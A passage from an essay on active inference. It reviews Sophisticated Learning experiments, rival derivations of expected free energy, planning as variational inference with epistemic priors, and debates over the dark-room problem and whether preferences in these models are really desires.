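In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) combine the two methods. Their algorithm searches a tree as sophisticated inference does, but updates the counts along each imagined branch, as a Bayes-adaptive planner does, and rewards novelty. It also uses later observations, including imagined ones, to revise its beliefs about earlier states, a step they call backward smoothing.

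Hodson and colleagues tested it in a world of 100 squares with food, water and a place to sleep. The agent dies if it goes 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. The location of each resource depends on the season, which the agent can see only from a hill in the middle. The hill doesn't reveal the resources. At each step the season stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes to the next one. The agent knows how the seasons change but has to learn where each resource is in each season. A trial ends when the agent dies or after 100 steps, and the agent keeps what it has learned for the next trial.

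An agent might see from the hill that it is winter, then walk two steps to a square where it has found food in winter. The probability that the season hasn't changed on the way is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If the food is missing, the agent can infer that winter is over. Backward smoothing lets an agent use a later observation to infer an earlier season. Agents using Sophisticated Learning often went to the hill after finding food in an unknown season. From the season they saw there, they could infer which season it had probably been when they found the food, and record the discovery under that season.

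The comparison included ordinary sophisticated inference and two Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learners, one with a bonus for squares it had rarely visited. All searched nine steps ahead. The table gives estimated average survival from 2,000 repetitions.

| Algorithm | Steps survived at the end of the first 20 trials | Steps survived at trial 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated Learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
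| Sophisticated inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive learner | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive learner with a bonus for rarely visited squares | 24.9 | 27.6 |

At trial 40, Sophisticated Learning survived 8 per cent longer than sophisticated inference and 35 per cent longer than the plain Bayes-adaptive learner. The two active inference methods eventually reached about the same level, but Sophisticated Learning reached it 40 per cent faster. The Bayes-adaptive learners did slightly better in the first five trials, which Hodson and colleagues attribute to the time the active inference methods spent visiting the hill.

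These results fit the idea that curiosity makes up for a short horizon. Knowledge of the seasons is useful for dozens of trials, so a planner that counts only reward within the next nine steps undervalues it. The kind of curiosity also matters, since the bonus for rarely visited squares made the Bayes-adaptive learner worse because it did not distinguish the hill from other squares.

When Hodson and colleagues gave the agents the correct tables from the start, the ranking changed. An ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learner now did better than sophisticated inference, most likely because the latter's information term made it visit the hill too often. Visits were still useful because the season remained hidden, but a planner that valued the information only for the food, water and sleep it led to made better use of them.

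The experiment can't show how much of the advantage comes from expected free energy. Sophisticated Learning also has backward smoothing, which could be added to a Bayes-adaptive learner, and Hodson and colleagues chose the world to test the strengths they expected their algorithm to have. They got similar results with the resources in other places, but they leave open how the algorithm would do on standard benchmarks. They cite a 2025 study of people choosing among three uncertain options. Active inference and reinforcement learning models of equal complexity predicted behaviour about equally accurately, but statistical comparison consistently favoured active inference.

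### How the tables change

In these agents, planning and learning affect each other. The tables determine G, and G determines which observations the agent will next use to revise the tables. An agent that climbs a hill to work out when it found its food is planning what it will learn. Demski's driver could not do this, because her critic only scored the road she took.

The revision is still ordinary predictive learning. When the agent finds food on a square in what it takes to be winter, it adds to the count it uses to predict food on that square in winter, in proportion to how sure it is of the season. The amount it adds doesn't depend on its preferences or on the G of the plan that brought it there. As Demski suspected, the quality of its planning is then limited by the tables that learning supplies.

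Hodson and colleagues found that Sophisticated Learning often failed because the agent had learned something false. Early in a run, it might record a resource under the wrong season, plan a route to that square, find nothing there and die before it could look elsewhere. In some runs the false belief grew stronger over time, even with backward smoothing. Searching further ahead wouldn't have helped, because the search relied on the same false belief.

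## Whether planning is the same inference as perception

The rat in the maze worked out where it was by minimizing variational free energy, F, but chose where to go by minimizing expected free energy, G. F measures a belief against observations the rat already has, whereas G measures a policy by future observations, some of which the rat will make only if it follows that policy.

The usual argument for the expected free energy, G, starts from the free-energy principle. If all of an organism's states change so as to minimise free energy, F, then the states that determine its policies must do so too. The only consistent belief it can hold about its own conduct is therefore that it will minimise free energy in the future. Because the future is uncertain, it has to use the free energy it expects. This argument requires G to be the result of extending F to future observations, but Millidge, Tschantz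 and Buckley (2020) worked through that extension in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and derived a different quantity.

### Extending F to the future

Millidge and colleagues argue that a future version of F should still compare a belief with the generative model and still be an upper bound on surprise. They take the formula for F, let the beliefs depend on the policy π, and average over the observations the agent forecasts. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from G in one term:

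free energy of the future = E_Q[ln Q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G = E_Q[ln Q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Here p̃(o,s) is the generative model with the agent's preferences built in. The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, while G uses the belief it holds beforehand. The average difference between the two logarithms is the expected information gain, so G equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity term in G comes from this subtraction rather than from variational inference.

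If anything, extending F to the future discourages exploration. F has one term for how badly the belief fits the data and another, called complexity, for how far the belief has moved from the prior. An agent that minimises F changes its belief only as far as the data justify. In the future version, the complexity term penalises any policy that would change the agent's beliefs. Millidge and colleagues therefore expect such an agent to pursue reward while exploring as little as possible.

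In the one-move maze, the size of this penalty depends on how the modeller builds in the preferences. The usual definition of G substitutes them for the rat's forecast of its observations but leaves what it infers from those observations unchanged. The free energy of the future is then 2.14 nats both for visiting the cue and for staying at the centre, so the rat has no reason to move. If the preferences instead replace the link from hidden states to observations, visiting the cue scores 2.83 nats and staying at the centre still scores 2.14, so neither method gives a bonus for information.

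The free energy of the future is an upper bound on the surprise the agent expects, measured against its preferences. Because of the subtraction, G is instead a lower bound on that surprise when the agent's inferences are accurate. For the cue, G is 1.45 while the expected surprise is 2.14. An agent can reduce this lower bound just by learning more, without making its observations any less surprising.

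Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts under a policy and what it wants to happen. The agent learns an accurate model from experience and makes a temporary copy that it biases towards its preferences. The new objective includes the information gain and, unlike G, reduces to F once an observation has arrived, so one function can serve for both perceiving and planning.

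However, the replacement equals the risk part of G without the ambiguity part. In the maze, the randomly flickering light would therefore score as highly as the informative cue, and a rat looking for food would be drawn to watch noise. Millidge and colleagues describe this departure from G as a further exploratory drive, towards states whose observations are uncertain.

### Future observations as hidden states

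Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, had already tried to bring beliefs and policies under one function. The generative model treats unknown things as hidden states, and an observation that hasn't arrived is unknown. They therefore give the agent beliefs about its future observations and sum free energy over all time steps, past and future. When an observation arrives, the belief about it becomes a certainty, and that step contributes ordinary F. The preference prior enters the model directly as a prior over future observations.

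The curiosity again comes from how the objective is defined. Generalised free energy averages over observations and states jointly, which preserves the dependence between them, but one of its terms treats them as independent. Parr and Friston point out that the epistemic part depends on this mismatch. If a modeller treated observations and states as independent throughout, the agent would update its beliefs by ordinary variational inference on a model with missing data.

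Putting preferences into the model also changes what the agent believes. A rat that prefers food now has a reason to expect it, and its beliefs about the states leading up to the food shift to match. Parr and Friston call this an optimistic distortion and relate it to research on human optimism. The distortion counts against a policy, so the rat favours policies that would lead to food with little distortion. In a T-maze, their simulated agent behaved as it would under the older scheme. But a perceiver that leaned towards what it wanted to see would be making a mistake, so the shared function has to treat the past differently, and Parr and Friston do this by making preferences about the past flat.

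### Asking what led to success

Millidge and colleagues describe an active inference agent as assuming that it has achieved its goals and inferring what it most probably did. Researchers in planning as inference, an older approach to control, pose the same problem. They typically define an event called success, with probability proportional to exp(reward), and compute the posterior over actions given that success occurs.

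That posterior can favour the action with the lower average reward. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.6. If both actions start out equally probable, the sure reward has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The gamble has a weight of 0.2 × exp(3) + 0.8 × exp(0), or 4.82. The posterior probability of the gamble is therefore 4.82 / 7.54, about 64 per cent.

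This is correct as an inference from evidence. Somebody who learned that the agent had succeeded, in this sense, should bet that it had gambled, and that if it gambled, it won with probability 0.83 rather than 0.2. An agent that uses the same calculation to choose acts as if having a goal made good luck more likely, a fault known as optimistic inference. The woman at the window is right to raise her probability of rain because she has seen that the grass is wet, but the agent deciding whether to gamble hasn't yet succeeded.

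In 2024, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that turns this kind of inference into planning. It adds to F the entropy of the agent's actions given its state, summed over time steps. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, so the correction penalises an agent for choosing its actions at random.

The benefit is easiest to see when an agent has to choose twice. Suppose one door leads to ten boxes, of which one, clearly labelled, holds a reward of 2 and the others are empty. Another door leads to a reward of 1 whatever the agent does next. Uncorrected inference weighs the first door by averaging over the ten later choices as if each were equally likely. That door gets a weight of (exp(2) + 9)/10, or 1.64, against 2.72 for the other, so the agent chooses it only 38 per cent of the time, even though it could read the label and find the reward. With the correction,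 the agent counts only its best later choice, so the door to the boxes gets a weight of 7.39 and the agent chooses that door.

The correction doesn't cure optimism by itself. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the gamble.

| Belief about the gamble's odds | Without the correction | With the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free to shift towards success | 64% | 100% |
| Held at the true 20 per cent | 40% | 0% |

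If the inference can still bend the odds, the correction just makes the agent gamble every time, because 4.82 is more than 2.72. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, describe the corrected method as maximising expected reward. Their appendix gives the quantity that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' theorem actually concerns:

(1/λ) ln E[exp(λ × total reward)]

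The number λ sets the agent's attitude to risk. At λ = 1, the gamble is worth 1.57 and the sure reward 1. At λ = 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.68, close to its average, so the agent refuses it. The two options are equally good at a λ of about 0.45. For the agent to maximise expected reward, the modeller must therefore either make λ very small or fix the agent's beliefs about chance events at the true odds.

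### Priors that depend on the belief

None of this makes an agent curious. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) adds curiosity by keeping F the same and giving the model three "epistemic priors" alongside the preference prior. The first makes a plan more probable if the states it leads to are hard to predict. The second makes a state more probable if its observations are easy to predict. The third makes a state-observation pair more probable if it would teach the agent a lot about the model's parameters. With these priors, F equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, so an agent that minimises F favours plans with a low G.

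de Vries and colleagues say that this resolves earlier difficulties in which "planning and inference were treated as conceptually distinct operations". They also call the result conceptual and say that they haven't yet tested it in simulations.

Unlike an ordinary prior, an epistemic prior changes during inference because it depends on the belief the agent is computing. Suppose one plan leads to one state with certainty and another leads to any of four states with equal probability. The prior on plans is proportional to the exponential of the entropy, so it makes the second plan four times as probable as the first. If the agent then improves its forecast and finds that only two of those states are possible, the prior makes the second plan only twice as probable. The agent therefore has to find a belief that is consistent with the priors that belief produces.

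Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, state openly that they constructed the priors to make F produce G, and did not choose them because they were plausible in themselves. In their tests, gradient descent reliably found a consistent solution. They compared several agents on three tasks:

- In a T-maze, a cue shows which arm holds the reward.
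- In the Reactivity Maze, a cue shows which of two goals is right. The agent can also adjust a knob that determines how reliably its moves work, or settle for a safe reward of 0.33 instead of 1.
- In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it.

| Agent | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze success | DoorKey success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
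| F with preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| F with the planning correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| F with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Not run |
| Standard G, scoring fixed sequences | 100% | 61% | Not run |

The last two methods need to list every state and observation, and DoorKey has too many. This is good evidence that the variational form has practical value. The Reactivity Maze also shows a drawback of planning fixed sequences, since the standard agent visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes.

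The agent with only the planning correction never visited the cue in either maze. Yet by the argument behind Good's theorem, an agent interested only in reward should visit the cue, since it helps the agent get the reward. This agent can't plan to act on what the cue shows, because its planned actions can depend on its location but not on what it has observed. The epistemic priors supply a reason for visiting the cue that its planning can't derive.

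### Two kinds of correction

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, published in June 2026, Nuijten and colleagues express all these methods as F plus different entropy terms. They prove that adding the epistemic priors is equivalent to adding certain entropies to F. The resulting objective contains G, but it is still a form of the inference that averages over the agent's later choices. They argue that an agent also needs the planning correction to plan properly with G.

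| Objective | What it adds to F with preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary inference | Nothing |
| Cross-entropy planning | The entropy of actions, given the state |
| Risk-minimising planning | The same, minus the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action |
| Full planning with G | The same as risk-minimising planning, plus twice the entropy of observations given the state and the parameters, minus their entropy given the state alone |

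The observation terms in the last row combine a penalty for ambiguity with a reward for novelty. Suppose an agent tests a rock that is equally likely to be good or bad, with a sensor that is right nine times in ten. The ambiguity is the entropy the reading would have if the agent already knew the rock's quality, which is 0.33 nats. Without that knowledge, the reading's entropy is 0.69. The difference of 0.37 (before rounding) is the novelty, which is larger than the ambiguity, so the reading slightly lowers the total. A sensor no better than chance would add 0.69 to the total because its readings would have no novelty.

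The first version of the theorem had a different list of terms. De Vries and colleagues measured ambiguity by the entropy of observations given the state alone, which would be 0.69 for the rock. Subtracting the novelty of 0.37 leaves 0.33, exactly the entropy that remains when the agent knows the rock's quality, so there is no separate reward for novelty. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) noticed this cancellation in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* and said that the priors needed revision. Their table of objectives included active inference without a separate planning correction. By June 2026, the ambiguity term had changed and the planning correction had been added.

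The theorem also relies on a planning result from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which compares policies under a fixed model. But the epistemic priors change with the belief, so the model changes as the agent compares policies. Nuijten and colleagues apply the result to the enlarged model without discussing this difference.

They tested the objectives in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method:

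- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with hidden holes. A scan makes all its later observations almost perfectly reliable.
- In RockSample, it can check any of three rocks with a noisy sensor, collect rocks for a reward or penalty, or leave for a reward of 1.
- In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan sharpens its observations for only one step.

| Method | Frozen Lake success | RockSample average reward | Wumpus World success |
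| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full planning with G | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and omits the novelty prior. It does well on Frozen Lake because scanning permanently reduces ambiguity there. In RockSample, a check affects only one reading, so its value lies in what the agent learns about the rock. Only the full method made these checks, and it collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks.

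These experiments show clearly that novelty matters to planners of this kind, but they are weaker evidence that an agent needs both the epistemic and planning corrections. Ordinary inference has neither, and every other method in the table includes the planning correction, so no agent had the epistemic terms without it. Nuijten and colleagues had tested such an agent in the earlier experiments, where it succeeded in every episode of both mazes and in 89 per cent of DoorKey episodes. The two corrections are mathematically distinct, but it remains to be shown that omitting the planning correction does much harm when the epistemic terms are included.

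RockSample also doesn't show that an agent needs curiosity for its own sake. The agent that checked the rocks earned four times as much as those that left, so a check can be valuable for the reward it leads to. Nuijten and colleagues say that without the novelty term a check has no value and leaving at once is optimal, but this is true only for planners that can't plan to use the readings.

### Inference after all, or any objective in disguise

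Proponents can reasonably say that planning has turned out to be variational inference. Nuijten and colleagues' algorithm uses message passing, as standard algorithms for computing posteriors do. Each part of the model exchanges summaries with its neighbours, and each update takes about as much computation as in belief propagation, the standard algorithm of this kind. De Vries and colleagues add that an agent can interrupt such a process at any time and still have a usable answer, which is harder with a search through a tree of plans.

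However, one can do the same with any objective. Given any score S for policies, one can multiply each policy's prior probability by exp(−S). Minimising F then makes a policy's probability proportional to this product, so policies with a low score become more likely. For example, a driver who prefers roads whose names come early in the alphabet can have a prior that falls steeply from A to Z. Her choice of road minimises F under that model, but this doesn't make choosing roads alphabetically a form of perception.

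The fact that planning can be written as inference is therefore weak evidence that the two are the same. It would be stronger if the added priors did the job that priors do in perception. The animal judging its food had a prior about the usual size, and it could learn from its meals that the prior was wrong. An epistemic prior rewards the agent for certain kinds of plan. It doesn't describe how the world usually is, so no observation could show it to be wrong. Planning does minimise a quantity with the form of F, but "prior" means something different there than it does in perception.

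The division between past and future also remains. De Vries and colleagues find it inelegant that an earlier method uses one cost function for past observations and another for future ones. Their own method uses a single cost function, but it attaches the epistemic priors only to future steps and replaces them with observations as time passes. This moves the difference from the cost function into the model.

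The procedures differ too. In perception, every adjustment to the agent's beliefs lowers F. The full planning objective adds some entropies and subtracts others, so the algorithm has to minimise over some quantities while maximising over others. The standard convergence guarantees for belief propagation don't apply. Nuijten and colleagues had to slow the updates to keep them stable, by an amount they chose separately for each method and environment. With those settings, the algorithm usually settled within 150 iterations.

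They also keep learning apart from planning. The agent updates its beliefs about the parameters only from real observations, and holds those beliefs fixed while it plans. They do this because the novelties of the steps only add up if each is measured against the same starting belief. But the rule also protects what the agent knows. Its imagined future is weighted towards what it prefers, so if it learned from imagined readings, it could convince itself that the rocks were good. The rule is close to the protected layer that Demski suspected, and the designers had to add it explicitly.

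In December 2025, a critic raised the general objection that prediction and planning are distinct kinds of cognitive work, and that the theory merely adds them together in one equation. One reply was that anyone with a large plan has to predict her own later choices. For example, a student who enrols in a four-year degree relies on the prediction that she will still be studying in the third year. If she expects to drop out, enrolling is a bad plan even if finishing the degree would be worthwhile.

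The reply is right that planning depends on self-prediction, as the ten boxes show. With uncorrected inference, the agent chose the wrong door because it mistakenly predicted that it would later pick one of the ten boxes at random. The planning correction replaces this with the prediction that it will pick the best box. The agent can't get this prediction from its past choices, since it may never have seen these boxes before, so it has to plan by working out which box is best. Similarly, if the student predicts that she will give up, she can accept the prediction, as a good forecaster would, or make it false by arranging to study with a friend.

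## Preferences written as beliefs

Suppose a student wants to finish her degree but expects to drop out. If she learns that most people with her marks graduate, she should change her expectation, but the news gives her no reason to change what she wants. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the facts, the believer should change the belief (mind-to-world fit), whereas a desire that doesn't match the facts gives the person a reason to change the facts (world-to-mind fit).

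In a 1957 example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "butter" is on the list and the man has bought margarine, he has to go back for butter. If the detective wrote "butter" for the margarine, he has to correct his notes. The two lists can contain the same words, so the difference lies in how each man uses his.

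The Humean theory of motivation holds that purposeful action requires both a belief and a desire, that desires don't reduce to beliefs, and that only desires move people to act. Someone who believes there is water in the kitchen won't get up to fetch it unless she also wants it. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) uses "desire" for any attitude in favour of something, from thirst to the judgement that an action is a duty.

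Proponents of active inference often present it as an alternative to this theory. They write what an agent wants as a probability distribution, the preference prior C(o). Junker and colleagues quote the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which describes this as replacing the notion of value with that of prior belief. On that reading, a thirsty woman expects to be drinking, finds that she isn't, and removes the error by going to the kitchen for a drink.

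### The dark room

Nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so it seems that an agent that acts to avoid surprise should find one and stay there until it starves. Critics call this the dark-room problem.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is about the objection that an organism minimizing surprise should stay in a dark room. It is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that the critics confuse the variety of an organism's sensations, which is lowest in the dark room, with its average surprise relative to a model, which is what the organism keeps low. The model includes what evolution has built into the organism's body as well as what it has learned. An animal whose model predicts a rich environment will find the room surprising and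 leave, while animals that live in dark caves have models that fit caves.

Suppose a woman's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 at any waking moment and divides the rest equally among four kinds of daytime scene. A cave beetle's model gives darkness a probability of 0.99.

| Whose model | Surprise of darkness (nats) | Surprise of any one daytime scene (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The beetle's | 0.01 | 5.99 |
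| The woman's, on entering the room | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| The woman's, after 900 dark moments, if she learns by counting | 0.10 | 3.74 |

The beetle should stay in the room and the woman should go out, even though the street is far more varied. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, conclude that the problem arises only from misunderstanding the word "surprise".

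The last row shows that this reply leaves out how learning changes the woman's expectations. Suppose her 0.05 comes from 100 earlier moments, of which 5 were dark. If somebody locks her in for another 900, she will have met darkness in 905 of 1,000 moments, and the street will now be more surprising than the room. When the door opens, she should stay inside. Friston's reply therefore works in the long run only if her expectation of daylight resists the evidence against it. If she should keep that expectation when the facts contradict it, and she acts to make it true, then it is a desire by the test of direction of fit.

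Appealing to hunger doesn't solve the dark-room problem. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, describes a reply in which the brain also predicts the state of the body, such as its blood sugar level. An animal that stays in the dark room gets hungry and thirsty, so its prediction errors grow until it leaves. But Sims asks why the animal doesn't learn to expect hunger. If its brain represented the innate expectation of being fed in the same way as everything else, prediction errors would revise it.

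Sims answers that the body itself can hold such expectations. Cyanobacteria, for example, have an internal clock that keeps photosynthesis to the day and a chemically incompatible process to the night. Photosynthesis at an unexpected time produces phosphate, which resets the clock. The tendency to run on a cycle of about 24 hours is genetic, and on this account natural selection revises it over generations. Sims thinks predictive processing, set within the free-energy principle, can largely answer the dark-room problem this way, but he is less sure that the answer has empirical content.

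Thornton raises the same worry in the conversation with Friston. He imagines robots that film football matches. All minimise surprise, but their designers gave them different ways of assigning probabilities. When a blob of pink pixels appears, one robot treats blobs as normal and does nothing. Another assigns a low probability to areas without texture, and wanders about the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag. A third has a model of what usually happens at football matches, identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution would select the robot with the lowest average free energy for its environment. Clark points out that a wood supports many kinds of animal, and doubts that the principle could single out one of them as the best.

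Natural selection may well explain why an animal has useful expectations. But the robots both minimise surprise and still do quite different things, so that rule doesn't determine what they pursue. Their probabilities determine it, as desires do on the Humean view.

### Whether an optimistic prediction is a desire

Defenders sometimes call the fixed expectations optimistic, because the agent predicts favourable outcomes such as a full stomach. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) first respond by adding to the dark room a drip with the right electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent that expects only a healthy body should be content in this "Homeostatic Room", but few people would stay there.

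A defender can add that people also expect to see their friends and go hiking. Sun and Firestone answer that these predictions count as optimistic only because these people want to see friends and hike. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. The theorist has to know what each person wants in order to list the right predictions, so the account still relies on desires, which it calls predictions. Sun and Firestone argue that evolution can't supply the list either, because the ascetic doesn't want what evolution would favour.

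Other defenders appeal to curiosity, since an agent that leaves the room now may predict better later. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how much later. They also mention a terminally ill patient who takes the trip she has always dreamed of, though she has little time left to benefit from better predictions.

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, also considers the problem serious. He argues that every solution based on predictive coding either fails to fit the evidence or demands more computation than a brain could manage. He thinks appealing to the free-energy principle may avoid this but turns the principle into an idealisation that no real creature literally satisfies. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, objects that free-energy theorists describe an organism's existence as stability in the face of disturbance, which a pendulum can also have. The description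 therefore doesn't explain why only the organism has its own survival as a goal. If she is right, showing that an organism "expects" to be fed doesn't show that it is trying to eat.

Gershman and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw ask whether a woman who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth is improbable for her. Sims suggests that a defender could reply that she may have learned to expect poverty, but a deeper prior leads her to expect food and other resources, and the ticket helps fulfil that expectation. He adds that the deeper such priors are, the more they look like states with high utility rather than high probability. This makes the reply workable, but it also supports the critics, because the priors that explain her choice are the ones that least resemble her forecasts.

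Clark accepts the revision of ordinary psychology that this suggests. As Junker and colleagues describe his view, a desire is a prediction of what the agent would observe if she acted, and its precision determines how strongly it moves her. Beliefs and desires would then be the same kind of state, with different weights and timescales. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) give a related answer, in which the brain prioritizes some predictions over others.

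This position is coherent and can accept that some predictions resist evidence. The difficulty is explaining what sets the weights. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent adjusts the precision of her own predictions as she sees fit, the explanation relies on the will it was meant to explain.

### Wanting and expecting come apart

In a December 2024 addition to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes observes that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. He considers this obvious and deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference. He had not yet seen a proponent deal with it in a way that made sense to him.

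Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, gives an example of wanting something without expecting it, in which he is about to reach for a slice of pizza. On the simplest version of the theory, his brain assigns a high probability to his already eating it, and he reaches out to make his sensations match that belief. Schwarz thinks this gets the explanation backwards, because he reaches out knowing that he isn't eating the pizza and wanting to be.

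He sees two basic problems. First, something has to produce the false expectation, and since people mostly "hallucinate" pleasant or useful states, that something must be a part of the mind that already has goals. Second, he needs accurate beliefs in order to act. To get the pizza, he has to know where it is, where his arm is and what lies between them. If his only representation of the scene has the slice in his mouth, he can't use it to guide his hand to the plate.

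The motor theory partly avoids this problem, because the false belief that starts a movement concerns only how the limb will feel, and the movement soon makes it true. But Schwarz still has to decide whether to reach for the pizza, ask somebody to pass it or order another one, which requires comparing his present situation with a future he doesn't yet expect.

Sun and Firestone give an example of someone who expects something without wanting it. A woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes little cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions drove actions, her prediction would make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, would encourage her. Instead, she makes the prediction so that she can stop it from coming true.

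A defender could say that someone who expects to drink too much doesn't know her own real prediction, or that her prediction has the form "I'll drink too much unless I prevent it". Sun and Firestone find the first reply implausible and the second hard to extend to other cases. An investor who expects the stock market to crash usually doesn't try to cause the crash, and may do nothing to prevent it either. On Clark's view, the defender could answer that the forecast has too little precision to drive action. But the investor may be almost certain of the crash. Confidence in a forecast and the forecast's power to motivate action must therefore be separate quantities, even if modellers call both precision.

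### Two theories of motivation

Junker and colleagues think much of this debate conflates two theories. One, which they call optimistic predictive processing, has only one kind of state, the precision-weighted prediction. It explains action by saying that the agent fulfils some predictions instead of revising them. In a 2009 simulation, for example, Friston and his co-workers first guided an agent through the correct sequence of movements without letting it act. When they then let it act, it reproduced the sequence because the demonstration had taught it to expect those movements, and that expectation served as its goal.

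The optimistic theory is simple, but Junker and colleagues argue that it can't explain everything people do. One problem, which they take from Klein's later work, concerns a woman who predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. This prediction has to be almost impossible to revise if it is to make her drink, but she should give it up at once when she learns that the water is contaminated. She can't do this by ordinary Bayesian learning, because then a long thirst would also count as evidence that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty. She would need a vast set of conditional predictions, with an exception for every circumstance. A Humean can say more simply that she keeps her beliefs about thirst and no longer wants this water.

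The version called preference predictive processing dates from 2015, when Friston and others introduced expected free energy. In this version the agent, like the rat in the maze, keeps its preferences in a separate table from its beliefs about the world. Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue. It correctly learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. The agent therefore wants one thing and expects another, as Byrnes's objection requires.

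This version also addresses the dark-room problem. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018), active inference without preferences fits an agent's beliefs to its surroundings, while adding preferences leads the agent to seek the sensations it prefers. The agent can then learn that the room is dark without coming to prefer darkness.

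Junker and colleagues conclude that the preferences have all the functional characteristics of desires. They guide the choice of action, have a world-to-mind direction of fit, and don't change when beliefs about the world change. Modellers can call them prior beliefs without contradicting this, because "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. Similarly, the shopper's list in Anscombe's example isn't a record of his purchases, even though it looks like one.

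Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer, who work within active inference, reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They argue that the models contain desires under another name, and support this with simulations of an agent in a dark room. They see no conflict between active inference and everyday talk of beliefs and desires. This answers Byrnes's charge of inconsistency, but it gives up the claim that the theory has replaced desires with something else.

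Some proponents still hold that the free-energy principle rules out desires because it describes nature without goals or rewards. Junker and colleagues reply that this follows only if the principle restricts which mechanisms an organism may contain. If it only allows any persisting system to be redescribed as minimising free energy, those mechanisms can include desires. This weaker reading fits better with the defence of the principle as almost tautological.

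### What is predicted and what is preferred

The separation is visible in risk, the part of expected free energy that compares the agent's forecast under a policy with its preferences:

KL[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)]

Suppose a thirsty woman gives herself a 0.9 chance of having a drink if she goes to the kitchen and 0.05 if she stays in her chair. Her preference distribution, C, assigns a probability of 0.95 to having a drink. The risk is 0.02 nats for going and 2.65 nats for staying, so she goes to the kitchen.

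If the modeller replaced C with her predictions, the risk would be zero for both policies, because each would lead to exactly what she predicts. She would have no reason to get up, except perhaps to learn something. If the modeller instead replaced her predictions with C, the risk would again be zero for both, because she would expect to have a drink wherever she went. The risk can guide her choice only because her predictions differ from C, and because she can change her predictions by acting but may not change either distribution just to make them agree.

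Both distributions can change by the same rule. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal by Noor Sajid and others, in which an agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. They imagine this agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it prefers spaghetti. It then orders spaghetti more often, which strengthens the preference, and ends up eating it every night. In the simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to prefer the obstacles.

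People learn what they like from experience, but one bite can be enough because the food tastes good or bad, which a count of meals doesn't record. Reinforcement learning represents this with a reward signal, and Junker and colleagues see no reason active inference couldn't use one too. The modeller would then need a rule for learning preferences other than Bayesian updating on what usually happens.

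### A patient who skips the test

Merging the two distributions has worse effects when the agent is uncertain about something its expectations can't change. Suppose a patient's symptoms give her a 20 per cent chance of having a disease. If she has it and goes untreated, her loss is 20, in units of log preference. If a test finds it in time, the loss falls to 2. The test never errs, and its discomfort adds a loss of 1.

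Skipping the test has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. Taking it has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, so she should take it. She can reach this conclusion while strongly preferring to be healthy, because her preference affects the losses and not the 20 per cent probability that she is ill.

A single distribution could hold both her evidence and her preference for health. If she prefers health to disease by 4 nats, the weight on disease is multiplied by exp(−4), or about 0.018, which reduces it from 0.2 to 0.0037. The weight on health stays at 0.8. After dividing by the sum, the probability of disease is 0.0037/0.8037, or about 0.5 per cent.

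| Probability of disease she uses | Expected cost of skipping | Expected cost of testing | Choice |
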